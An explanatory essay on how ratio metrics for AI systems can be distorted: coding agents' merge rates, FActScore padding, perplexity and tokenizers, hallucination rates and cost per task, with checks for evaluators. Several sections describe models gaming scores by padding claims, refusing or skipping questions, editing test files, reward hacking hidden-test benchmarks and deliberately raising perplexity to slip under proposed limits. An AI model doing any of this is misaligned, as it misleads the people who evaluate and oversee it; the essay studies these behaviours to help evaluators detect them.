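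Codex ranks first in every column but the last. The order of the other agents depends heavily on the method. In Logicstar's data, Cursor ranks third if only closed requests count and last if all requests count, because about a third of its requests were still open. The merge rate of Google's Jules, which is not in the table, varies even more, from 43.3% according to Amplifying to 93.0% according to Logicstar. The trackers may cover different periods and find different requests, and Amplifying warns that some of its counts are estimates that can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.

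Logicstar leaves out open pull requests because they are either under review or forgotten, and neither is a success or a failure. One reason to count them is that people often abandon poor work without formally rejecting it. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 1,993 of Copilot's bug fixes. Projects merged 845, closed 713 and left 435 open. The merge rate is 42.4% with the open requests included and 54.2% without them.

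It can even be unclear which pull requests have a decision. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) excluded 4,000 of 33,600 AIDev requests, including 2,107 of Copilot's 4,971, because their records contained no merge or closure. But *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) classifies only 6.9% of almost the same set, or about 2,300 requests, as open. Some of the requests Chung and Hassan excluded must therefore have had an outcome that was missing from the event records they used.

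### Drafts and private work

Logicstar warns against judging agents' quality by their merge rates, because products open pull requests at different stages. Copilot opens a draft before anyone has approved its work, while Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the result.

Suppose two coding agents each get 100 tasks and produce 60 acceptable solutions. The first opens a draft pull request for every task, so its merge rate is 60%. The second shows its work privately to its users, who discard 35 of the 40 bad solutions and open pull requests for the remaining 65. Its merge rate is 60 out of 65, or 92%, because most of its failures never became pull requests and so aren't counted.

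The speed of decisions fits this explanation. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found that half of Codex's resolved requests were decided within an hour, compared with a median of 13 hours for Copilot and 9 for Devin. Some Codex users had probably decided to accept the code before they opened the request. Some projects may also have reviewed the code less carefully. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of requests made with OpenAI's tools went from initial development to an outcome without a recorded review.

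One partial remedy is to report drafts separately. *aavetis/PRarena* (Willison, 2025) describes a tracker that plots one success rate for all of an agent's pull requests and another for those marked as ready. This makes Copilot's figures easier to compare with those of other agents, but it still omits the solutions that Codex users discarded in private.

Stephen Toub of Microsoft reports that between May 2025 and March 2026, engineers used Copilot's agent to open 878 pull requests in the main code repository for .NET, the company's software platform. Of these, 535 were merged, 253 were closed without being merged, and 90 were still open. The closed requests included 56 that changed no code. Toub used an AI model to sort the closures by cause and counted 112 as abandoned, mostly drafts that GitHub closed automatically after 30 days without activity.

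| Requests counted | Number | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 60.9% |
| Merged or closed (Toub's headline rate) | 788 | 67.9% |
| Merged or closed, without those that changed no code | 732 | 73.1% |
| Merged or closed, without abandoned drafts | 676 | 79.1% |

Toub attributes the abandoned drafts to poor management of the backlog, because nobody reviewed them in time. This may be fair for many, but a reviewer could also have glanced at a draft, seen that it was poor and ignored it. Leaving all 112 out assumes that they would have done as well as the rest. Comparing the resulting 79.1% with the 87.1% for Microsoft's own programmers would also be misleading, since the 87.1% still includes any drafts they abandoned.

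People added their own code to 52% of the merged Copilot pull requests, so a merge does not show that the agent finished the job alone. Among pull requests with a decision, projects merged 86.2% of those with such help and 55.1% of those without it. The gap overstates the effect of helping, because engineers were unlikely to repair pull requests they had already decided to reject.

### Different tasks and different users

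The merge rate also depends on what people ask an agent to do. In Toub's data, it ranged from 84.7% for removing old code to 54.5% for improving performance. Suppose one agent has those rates and receives 80 removal tasks and 20 performance tasks. Its overall rate is 78.7%. A second agent is 2 percentage points better at both kinds of task, but receives 20 removal tasks and 80 performance tasks. Its overall rate is 62.5%, so it ranks lower despite being the better agent, as in Simpson's paradox.

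Yet this mix effect explains little of the gap between Codex and Copilot in AIDev. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), fixes make up 40% of Copilot's requests and 20% of Codex's. Copilot's merge rates are 61% for documentation, 38% for new features and 42.4% for fixes, or 42.7% for the three combined. With Codex's mix of these types, Copilot's combined rate would be 42.6%, because it would have fewer fixes but more features, which are merged slightly less often. Codex merged 81.6% of its fixes, so its lead over Copilot is about as large for fixes as it is overall. These categories are broad, though, and a "fix" might mean correcting one character or redesigning part of a program.

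Devin's lead over Copilot, by contrast, depends on the type of task. It is almost 11 percentage points across all requests but only half a point for fixes, where Devin's rate is 42.9%. Excluding open requests raises Copilot's rate for fixes to 54.2%, and Devin would stay ahead only if more than a fifth of its fixes were open. That is unlikely, since *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* reports that Copilot had a notably higher share of open requests than the other agents.

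The projects differ as well. Logicstar finds that people use Codex mainly on projects with ten stars or fewer, and that agents' merge rates tend to be lower on more popular ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) kept only closed requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, and 61.3% of those had been merged. For projects with more than 100 stars, the corresponding rate is about 77%. The study then removed 1,249 requests that no person had commented on. This suited its purpose of finding out why people accept or reject agents' work, but it also removed any good requests that someone had merged without comment.

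Merge rates may depend most on who submits the pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used 64 features of 40,214 requests to predict which ones projects would merge. The submitter's characteristics were the dominant predictors for both human and agent requests. An agent whose users are mostly experienced contributors to their projects could therefore have a high merge rate even if its code is no better than its rivals'.

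## Scores that compare language models

Several published scores for language models have denominators that depend on the model, such as the number of claims in its answer or the number of tokens in a text. One model can therefore score higher than another because their units differ, even if its answers are no better. A coding agent's merge rate also depends on which pull requests its users open.

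### The share of claims that are true

Factual precision is the fraction of a text's claims that a trusted source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a version for long answers in *FACTSCORE*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators divided each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because many of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

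For an answer $y$ that makes $n(y)$ claims, of which the source supports $k(y)$,

$$\text{FActScore}=\text{average of }\frac{k(y)}{n(y)}\text{ over the prompts that the model answers}.$$

A model therefore affects its score through how many claims it makes and also through which prompts it answers, since the average excludes refusals instead of counting them as zero. The last two rows of this table recalculate the scores from the published shares of supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims.

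| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Published FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score if refusals count as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Score if irrelevant claims don't count | 49.5% | 64.5% | 85.4% |

All three systems are long out of date. Their order is the same in every row, but the gaps between them depend on these choices. ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from about 16 points to 8 if refusals count as zero. PerplexityAI, which was connected to a search engine, often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and its score rises 14 points if those claims are excluded.

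Neither way of scoring refusals is clearly right. Counting a refusal as zero makes "I don't know" as bad as a biography in which every claim is false, but leaving refusals out of the average lets a model raise its score by refusing difficult prompts. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. A model with those scores would average 48% if half the prompts were about the best-known people and half about the most obscure. If refusals were left out, it could raise that average to 80% by refusing to write about the obscure people.

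Shorter answers also raise the score. All three systems made more mistakes later in a biography, probably because they began with well-known facts such as nationality and profession, and because early errors led to later ones. Stopping after a few sentences would leave out the least reliable claims. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by abstaining too often or by writing fewer facts. They don't suggest that any of the three systems did so to improve its score.

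### Padding a biography

A model can also raise its factual precision by mixing real content with claims that nobody would dispute, just as adding trivial tests raises a pass rate. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that only said "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score.

Their remedy, Core, is a filter that chooses which claims to check. It begins with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". It then gives each claim $c$ in the answer a weight that depends on how surprising the claim would be to someone who knew only those statements:

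$$w(c)=-\log P(c\mid\text{obvious statements}).$$

A claim's weight is near zero if the claim is almost certain in advance and large if it is unusual. A separate language model estimates the probabilities.

Core then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. Suppose an answer states that Michael Collins was a pilot, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11. The last claim implies the other two, so Core keeps only the last. It also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the original text, because the program that divides an answer into claims sometimes makes mistakes. The final score is the share of the selected claims that the source supports.

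The logarithm also means that splitting a claim into two independent claims adds no weight. The probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities, so the weight of the combined claim equals the sum of the separate weights. When the combined claim is less likely than that product, Core selects it over the separate claims. For example, a model that doesn't know how a coin landed might write both that it landed heads and that it landed tails. One of these claims is right, but the combined claim is impossible, so Core selects the combined claim and gives the answer a score of 0.

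To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older GPT-2, to write bad biographies. One version of each model learned to state the obvious and another to repeat easy facts. The table compares their biographies with ordinary ones from Mistral.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
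| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral does with ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, and the researchers suggest that a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it.

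They also took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the models trained to write badly. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never on Core.

Padding raises a score less when the original score is high, as expected from the rule for adding units to an average. On medical questions, under another metric, SAFE, Mistral's ordinary answers scored 83.4% and its uninformative ones 83.6%. Core lowered the ordinary answers' score to 71.3%. Because Core can considerably change a score even for text that wasn't written to inflate it, scores with and without Core aren't comparable.

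Claim size affected the score much less than padding did. When Jiang and colleagues used a method that divides text into smaller claims, the score of Mistral's ordinary biographies fell from 54.0% to 53.9%. Splitting true and false claims at about the same rate leaves their proportions unchanged.

These experiments show that FActScore can be gamed, but the researchers wrote the bad examples and trained the models to imitate them. The results don't show that any developer has inflated a published score this way, or that a model rewarded for factual precision would learn to do so. Jiang and colleagues warn that Core depends on the accuracy of its component models and won't stop every exploit. An answer with only one claim would still score 100% under Core if the claim were surprising and true, however much the answer left out.

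### What a reward for precision encourages

Jiang and colleagues note that researchers had already trained models to do well on FActScore and cite evidence that training for factuality can conflict with completeness and relevance. The arithmetic makes this conflict likely. Suppose a model could include 10 claims that are each 98% likely to be true, 10 that are 80% likely and 10 that are 60% likely. If it includes only the first 10, it can expect 98% of its claims to be true. Including all 30 lowers that share to about 79% but raises the expected number of true claims from 9.8 to 23.8.

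| Claims included | Expected true | Expected false | Factual precision | True minus false | True minus twice false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 98% | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Best 20 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 89% | 15.6 | 13.4 |
| All 30 | 23.8 | 6.2 | 79% | 17.6 | 11.4 |

A model rewarded for factual precision alone would write the shortest answer. It could score even higher by making a single claim, if one was more certain than the rest.

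The last two columns replace the ratio with a total that includes a penalty for errors. If a true claim earns 1 and a false one costs $c$, a claim with probability $p$ of being true is worth including when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is one half, so all 30 claims are worth including. With a penalty of 2 it is two-thirds, so the model should stop at 20. Unlike Dinkelbach's $\lambda$, this threshold doesn't rise as the model's other claims become more reliable. A developer can set it according to how harmful errors are.

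However, a total also rises by 1 for every claim like "Biden is a human", so it would encourage padding, much as summed step scores led a mathematics model to write "Solve" repeatedly. A reward for detail therefore needs something like Core's filter to decide which claims count. It also needs a separate check on relevance, since a fact about the wrong person can still be surprising.

### Perplexity and the length of a token

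Perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, has a similar problem with its denominator. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss.

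Let $p_1$ to $p_n$ be the probabilities of a text's $n$ tokens, and $P$ their product, which is the probability of the whole sequence. Then

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{\ln p_1+\dots+\ln p_n}{n}=-\frac{\ln P}{n},\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{-\ln P/n}=P^{-1/n}.$$

A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

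The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models give the same 40-byte text the same probability, $2^{-40}$, but one model's tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens and the other's splits it into 8.

| | 10 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-40}$ |
| Log-perplexity | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 32 |
| Bits per byte | 1 | 1 |

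The two models predict the text equally well, but one has twice the perplexity of the other. Longer tokens make a model look worse because each one contains more text to predict.

The last row divides by a fixed unit instead. If the text has $B$ bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 P}{B}=\frac{n}{B}\times\frac{\text{log-perplexity}}{\ln 2}.$$

Changing the tokenizer doesn't change the number of bytes in a text, so a per-byte score is suitable for comparing two models on the same text. But a Russian letter normally takes two bytes and an English letter takes one, so the score shouldn't be used to compare one model's skill in the two languages.

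Another solution is to recalculate both models' perplexities with the same token count. *The weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized* multiplies a model's log-perplexity by its number of tokens, which recovers the total loss for the text. In the example above, the 8-token model's total loss is 8 × 3.47, or 27.7. Dividing this by the other model's 10 tokens gives 2.77, which is a perplexity of 16, the same as the other model's.

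Even this correction is approximate. A model's true probability for a text is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that could produce it, but the standard calculation uses only one sequence. The full sum takes much more computation.

Real tokenizers differ enough to noticeably affect log-perplexity. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer produces sequences that average 85% of the length of Llama's. If a model had the same total loss under both tokenizers, its log-perplexity would be about 18% higher with GPT-4's.

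### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

The choice of unit became a question of AI policy in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). As a first step, OpenAI published results for its own base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had reinforcement learning.

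In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training. Until early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Log-perplexity is averaged per token, and the models may not split the same test code into the same tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the chart may not correct for a new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives GPT-4o's log-perplexity as about 0.904. If the new tokenizer split the code into just 2% fewer tokens than the old one, the same predictions would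 give 0.886 with the old tokenizer. The difference of 0.018 equals about ten months of progress at the earlier rate.

An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore distort the flat part of the chart, but it is much less likely to explain the recent acceleration. To lower log-perplexity from 0.90 to 0.74 in a year without better predictions, a developer would need a tokenizer that produced about a fifth more tokens from the same code. Developers usually want fewer tokens, because shorter sequences take less computing.

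Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small. The blog calls it possible but doubtful that the acceleration is an artefact. Ord also objected that newer models train more on code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on that objection. Ivanov measured 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a mixture of other material, using a log-perplexity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to the main finding. However, these models are not OpenAI's, so the chart could still have a bias of its own.

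### Raising perplexity on purpose

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers usually benefit from a low perplexity because it makes their models look good, but a high one would help them stay within such a limit.

If the limit were defined per token, a developer could raise a model's log-perplexity by using a tokenizer with longer tokens. Suppose developers agreed not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.80, and one of them had a model at 0.78. A tokenizer that produced 5% fewer tokens would raise this to 0.82 if the model predicted the text equally well. The developer would have to train the model with the new tokenizer, which might change its predictions slightly. Defining the limit in bits per byte would prevent developers from raising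 the figure this way.

Using a fixed unit wouldn't prevent a developer from making the model's predictions worse in some harmless way. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite in any unit, though it could be extremely capable.

Anthropic's objection is closer to Ivanov's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but describes three drawbacks of using it as a limit. One is that developers could game it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss got worse but the model didn't, and avoid the limit with almost no downside. oaoage adds that changing the format of the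 evaluation could also change the measured loss. These objections concern how developers train and test models, and they would apply even if every company used the same tokenizer.

Another drawback is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan also worries that the limit would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

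Ivanov estimated how much improvement a perplexity limit would miss. Among the 19 models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, while the best models of this kind improved 13.3 points a year overall. If the same proportions held at the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

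Anthropic published a loss curve with Kaplan's article, but readers can't use it to rank the two companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Reporting both curves in bits per byte wouldn't be enough, because some texts are easier to predict than others. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

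So far, the warnings about gaming are predictions. Companies have had little reason to raise their perplexity on purpose, because the limit is only a proposal.

### Wrong answers and skipped questions

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. The rate divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it didn't answer correctly:

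$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{skipped}}.$$

This score measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, rather than how much knowledge it has. This is useful because a model with little knowledge can still indicate when it lacks an answer. But the score's name suggests a measure of how often the model's statements are false, which can rank models differently.

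Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 25 wrong, and skips 25. Model B gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and skips 8. The table also includes two altered versions of model B.

| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 33% |
| Model B | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Model B after learning the 8 answers it skipped | 88 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 12% |
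| Model B if it withholds 20 right answers | 60 | 12 | 28 | 30% | 17% |

Model B has a higher hallucination rate than model A, although it makes fewer than half as many errors. A user who asks both models the same questions will get more false answers from model A.

Learning can make the rate worse. If model B learns the answers to the 8 questions it used to skip, its rate rises from 60% to 100%, because all its remaining failures are wrong answers. Model B could instead lower its rate from 60% to 30% by skipping 20 questions it would have answered correctly, because each skip adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. It would still make 12 errors, and its users would get 20 fewer right answers.

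A score with a fixed denominator avoids both problems. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones and dividing by all 100 questions gives 25% for model A and 68% for model B. The version that learned more scores 76% and the one that withheld answers scores 48%. Under this rule, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A low score can still mean either that a model knows little or that it guesses a lot, so readers also need the counts of right, wrong and skipped answers.

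This example shows how the rate could mislead or be gamed, but it isn't evidence that any model skips questions it could answer correctly. A developer might have a good reason to train a model to skip more questions. In medicine, for example, a wrong answer may do much more harm than no answer.

### The cost of a solved task

Developers advertise prices per token, but users usually want a task done. In this hypothetical comparison, the model that costs a fifth as much per token costs more per solved task.

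| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Tasks solved out of 100 | 40 | 75 |
| Total cost of 100 attempts | $20 | $30 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.50 | $0.40 |

The price per token omits two things that determine the cost per solved task, the length of an attempt and its chance of success:

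$$\text{cost per solved task}=\frac{\text{price per token}\times\text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

Cost per attempt corrects for wordy answers and for differences between tokenizers, but treats a failed attempt as equal to a successful one.

A user of model C can solve any task for an average of 50 cents, its cost per solved task, by retrying after each failure, but only if every attempt has an independent 40% chance of success. If model C always solves the same 40 tasks and fails the other 60, retrying adds to the bill and solves nothing. The cost per solved task also ignores the value of solving more tasks. Switching from C to D costs an extra $10 per 100 tasks and solves 35 more, or about 29 cents for each additional task solved.

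A failed attempt can cost a person's working time as well as tokens. If that time is worth $1 per failure, model C costs $80 for 40 solved tasks, or $2.00 each, while model D costs $55 for 75, or about 73 cents each. A small advantage in success rate can then outweigh a large difference in price.

Because cost per solved task is still a ratio, a model can lower it by refusing hard tasks. Suppose model D solves 75 of 100 tasks for $30, or 40 cents per solved task. If it instead refuses the 50 hardest tasks at no cost, 30 of which it would have solved, it solves 45 of the other 50 for $15. Its cost per solved task falls to 33 cents, even though 30 more people have to get their work done another way. For a fair comparison, both models should attempt the same tasks, and the tester should report how many each one solved and what it spent.

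## Tests for detecting a changed unit

An evaluator who sets the tasks can run checks to help determine whether a score rose because the work improved or because the units being averaged changed. The table lists seven, roughly in the order an evaluator of coding or other AI agents would use them.

| Check | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | Lists the tasks before the run and counts every unfinished one as a failure | Dropping |
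| Counts | Reports the numerator and denominator, with alarms on both | Moves that change the number of units |
| Fixed-unit score | Recalculates the score per assigned task, per byte or on the evaluator's own tests | Splitting, merging and padding |
| Split-and-merge test | Regroups finished work without changing its content, then scores it again | Whether the score rewards regrouping |
| Decomposition | Separates changes in the mix of tasks from changes in the results | A shift towards easy tasks |
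| Held-out outcome | Compares the score with a result that played no part in it | Gains that exist only in the score |
| Transcripts | Reads the record of what the agent did | How the units changed, and sometimes why |

The evidence for these checks is uneven. Some follow from arithmetic, but studies of hidden tests and transcripts mostly concern other kinds of cheating, such as looking up the answers.

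### Fixing the tasks before the run

A fixed list of tasks stops an agent from improving its score by leaving work undone, if every unfinished task counts as a failure. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of this rule in *Incident-Arena*, which tests agents that repair faults in running software. They set 20 tasks, each with a one-hour limit, and settled their retry policy before the evaluation. They reran a task only if their own equipment or software had failed. An agent failed the task if it ran out of time, made an invalid repair, or still refused on security grounds after three retries. Under a rule like this, Composer would have gained nothing by making broken tool calls.

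Evaluators also need a rule for scoring runs in which an agent cheats. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that evaluators may be able to discard such runs when they are rare, but might automatically mark them as failures when they are common. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 30. Its success rate is 67% (60 of 90) if the cheating runs are discarded and 60% (60 of 100) if they count as failures.

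| Treatment of the 10 runs with cheating | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Discard them | 60 of 90 (66.7%) |
| Count them as failures | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Discarding runs in which an agent cheats lets it drop those tasks from its average. The effect is small if cheating is rare. For example, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 programming tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. Discarding those 5 instead of counting them as failures could change the score by at most 1 percentage point.

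The measured rate of cheating depends on which runs count. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reported how often agents took them, across all runs and across only those in which the agent engaged with the task. GPT-5.4 took them in 50.0% of runs by both measures. Kimi took them in 20.8% of all runs but 46.8% of engaged runs, which implies that it engaged in fewer than half. Kimi appears much more honest than GPT-5.4 by the first measure and about as honest by the second. The rate across all runs is closer to what a user would experience, while the rate across engaged runs better reflects how the model behaves when it tries.

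### Counts and fixed units

Microsoft's advice to report the numerator and denominator beside every ratio also applies to agents. For a coding agent, useful counts include tests added, deleted and skipped, edits made, questions asked, and tasks abandoned. Additions and deletions need separate counts because an agent that adds ten trivial tests and deletes ten failing ones raises the pass rate without changing the total number of tests.

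An alarm can work like the check for sample ratio mismatch. Suppose an agent has made invalid tool calls on 5% of its tasks. In the next 1,000 tasks, the evaluator would expect about 50 tasks with invalid calls, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the tasks are independent. A count of 80 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected count. Real tasks often arrive in batches of similar work, so the evaluator should also check how much the count has varied from week to week. After an alarm, the evaluator should examine the runs, because a harder set of tasks or a software fault could also raise the count.

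Recalculating the score in a fixed unit shows how much of an improvement remains. The evaluator might use the share of assigned tasks completed, or run tests that the agent cannot change. For example, CAISI's programming evaluation restores the original test files before grading. Its reviewers found that all five models they examined had edited test files at least once, o4-mini most often. Some edits changed the expected answers and others made the program skip failing tests, but none affected the score.

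That protection covers only the official tests. If the agent had also reported its own pass rate, skipping tests would have raised it.

### Splitting and merging finished work

The split-and-merge test measures how much a score depends on how an agent divides its work into units. The evaluator regroups finished outputs without changing their content, then scores them again. For example, the evaluator might combine several tests into one, join the steps of a mathematical solution, or treat all the pull requests that fix one issue as a single request.

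An evaluator testing whether regrouping can game a pass rate has to look for the most favourable regrouping, for instance by splitting the successes and merging the failures. If 7 of 10 tests pass, cutting only the passing tests in two gives 14 of 17, or 82%. Cutting every test in two gives 14 of 20, which is still 70%, so an evaluator who tried only that might wrongly conclude that splitting can't raise the pass rate.

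Scoring the unchanged outputs several times also helps, especially if the grader is a language model. If those scores vary by 2 points, a 1-point change after splitting could be noise.

So far, the test has shown only that the score has a weakness. To learn whether an agent benefited from it, the evaluator can convert the agent's old and new outputs to the same units and compare them. In the earlier example, a function with 11 decision points is scored by average complexity per function. One agent splits it into six functions, while another removes five unnecessary decisions and then splits it into four. The last column shows the complexity after the pieces are merged back into one function.

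| | Decision points | Functions | Average complexity | Complexity after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Split only | 11 | 6 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Simplified and split | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 7 |

The two agents' averages are almost the same, but only the second agent's improvement remains after merging. The first agent's work may still be useful if the shorter functions are easier to read.

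Adding trivial units is a useful companion to the splitting test, because a score can stay stable when units are split and still rise when trivial ones are added. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern for factual precision in their experiments.

Fu and colleagues check that a correct repair passes each of their tasks and that doing nothing fails. An evaluator could add a third control, a program that only splits, merges or pads units. If its score rises, the metric needs to change before anyone uses it to compare agents.

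Regrouping can be hard to do without changing content. A test that checks ten things may stop at the first failure, so splitting it can reveal nine previously hidden results. The evaluator should run all ten checks before regrouping the results. Combining the code from several pull requests is easy, but nobody can know for certain whether a reviewer would have accepted the combined version.

### Separating mix from performance

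When an agent's workload changes, a decomposition can show how much of the change in its score comes from the new mix of tasks. The American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955 for comparing rates between populations. Let $w_{i1}$ and $w_{i2}$ be the share of tasks of kind $i$ in the first and second period, and $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$ the success rates on them. The change in the overall score $R$ is

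$$R_2-R_1=\sum_i\frac{w_{i1}+w_{i2}}{2}\,(r_{i2}-r_{i1})+\sum_i\frac{r_{i1}+r_{i2}}{2}\,(w_{i2}-w_{i1}).$$

The first sum, the performance effect, weights each kind's change in success rate by its average share of the workload. The second, the mix effect, weights each kind's change in share by its average success rate.

In the two-week example of Simpson's paradox, the agent's success rate fell from 90% to 85% on easy tasks and from 40% to 30% on hard tasks. Meanwhile, easy tasks grew from 80% to 95% of the workload.

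| Effect in percentage points | Performance | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 0.875 × (−5) = −4.375 | 0.875 × 15 = +13.125 |
| Hard tasks | 0.125 × (−10) = −1.25 | 0.35 × (−15) = −5.25 |
| Total | −5.625 | +7.875 |

Worse performance lowered the score by about 5.6 points and the easier mix raised it by about 7.9, for a net gain of 2.25. The performance effect would be −6 points with the first week's mix and −5.25 with the second week's. Kitagawa's method uses the midpoint, which avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline.

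The decomposition is reliable only if tasks are labelled honestly. Suppose an agent completes 72 of 80 easy tasks and 8 of 20 hard ones. It then relabels ten easy tasks as hard, six of which it had completed. Its record becomes 66 of 70 easy tasks and 14 of 30 hard ones. The overall score is still 80%, but the formula gives a performance gain of 4.9 points and an equal loss from the change in mix. This is the Will Rogers phenomenon again. The evaluator should therefore assign the categories before the run, without using the agent's description of the task.

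Even with fixed labels, the tasks within a category can become easier. Finer categories reduce that problem but leave fewer tasks in each, so chance has more influence on the success rates.

### Comparing with a held-out outcome

An evaluator can also compare the score with an outcome that the agent was not trying to improve, such as its results on hidden tests or the number of faults that users report in the following month. If the score rises while the outcome does not improve, the evaluator has a reason to investigate. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

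*EvilGenie* hid 30% of the tests for each programming problem, up to ten. A program that just stores the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. The paper tested three coding agents this way on 145 problems with clear specifications. The published percentages imply that nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two were reward hacks, three used shortcuts that worked for only some inputs, and four were honest attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly.

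The hidden tests also missed three of the five reward hacks. In two, the agent had stored some answers but still failed the visible tests. In the third, it had edited the testing script even though its solution was correct. A held-out outcome is better at showing whether the work is good than whether the agent followed the rules.

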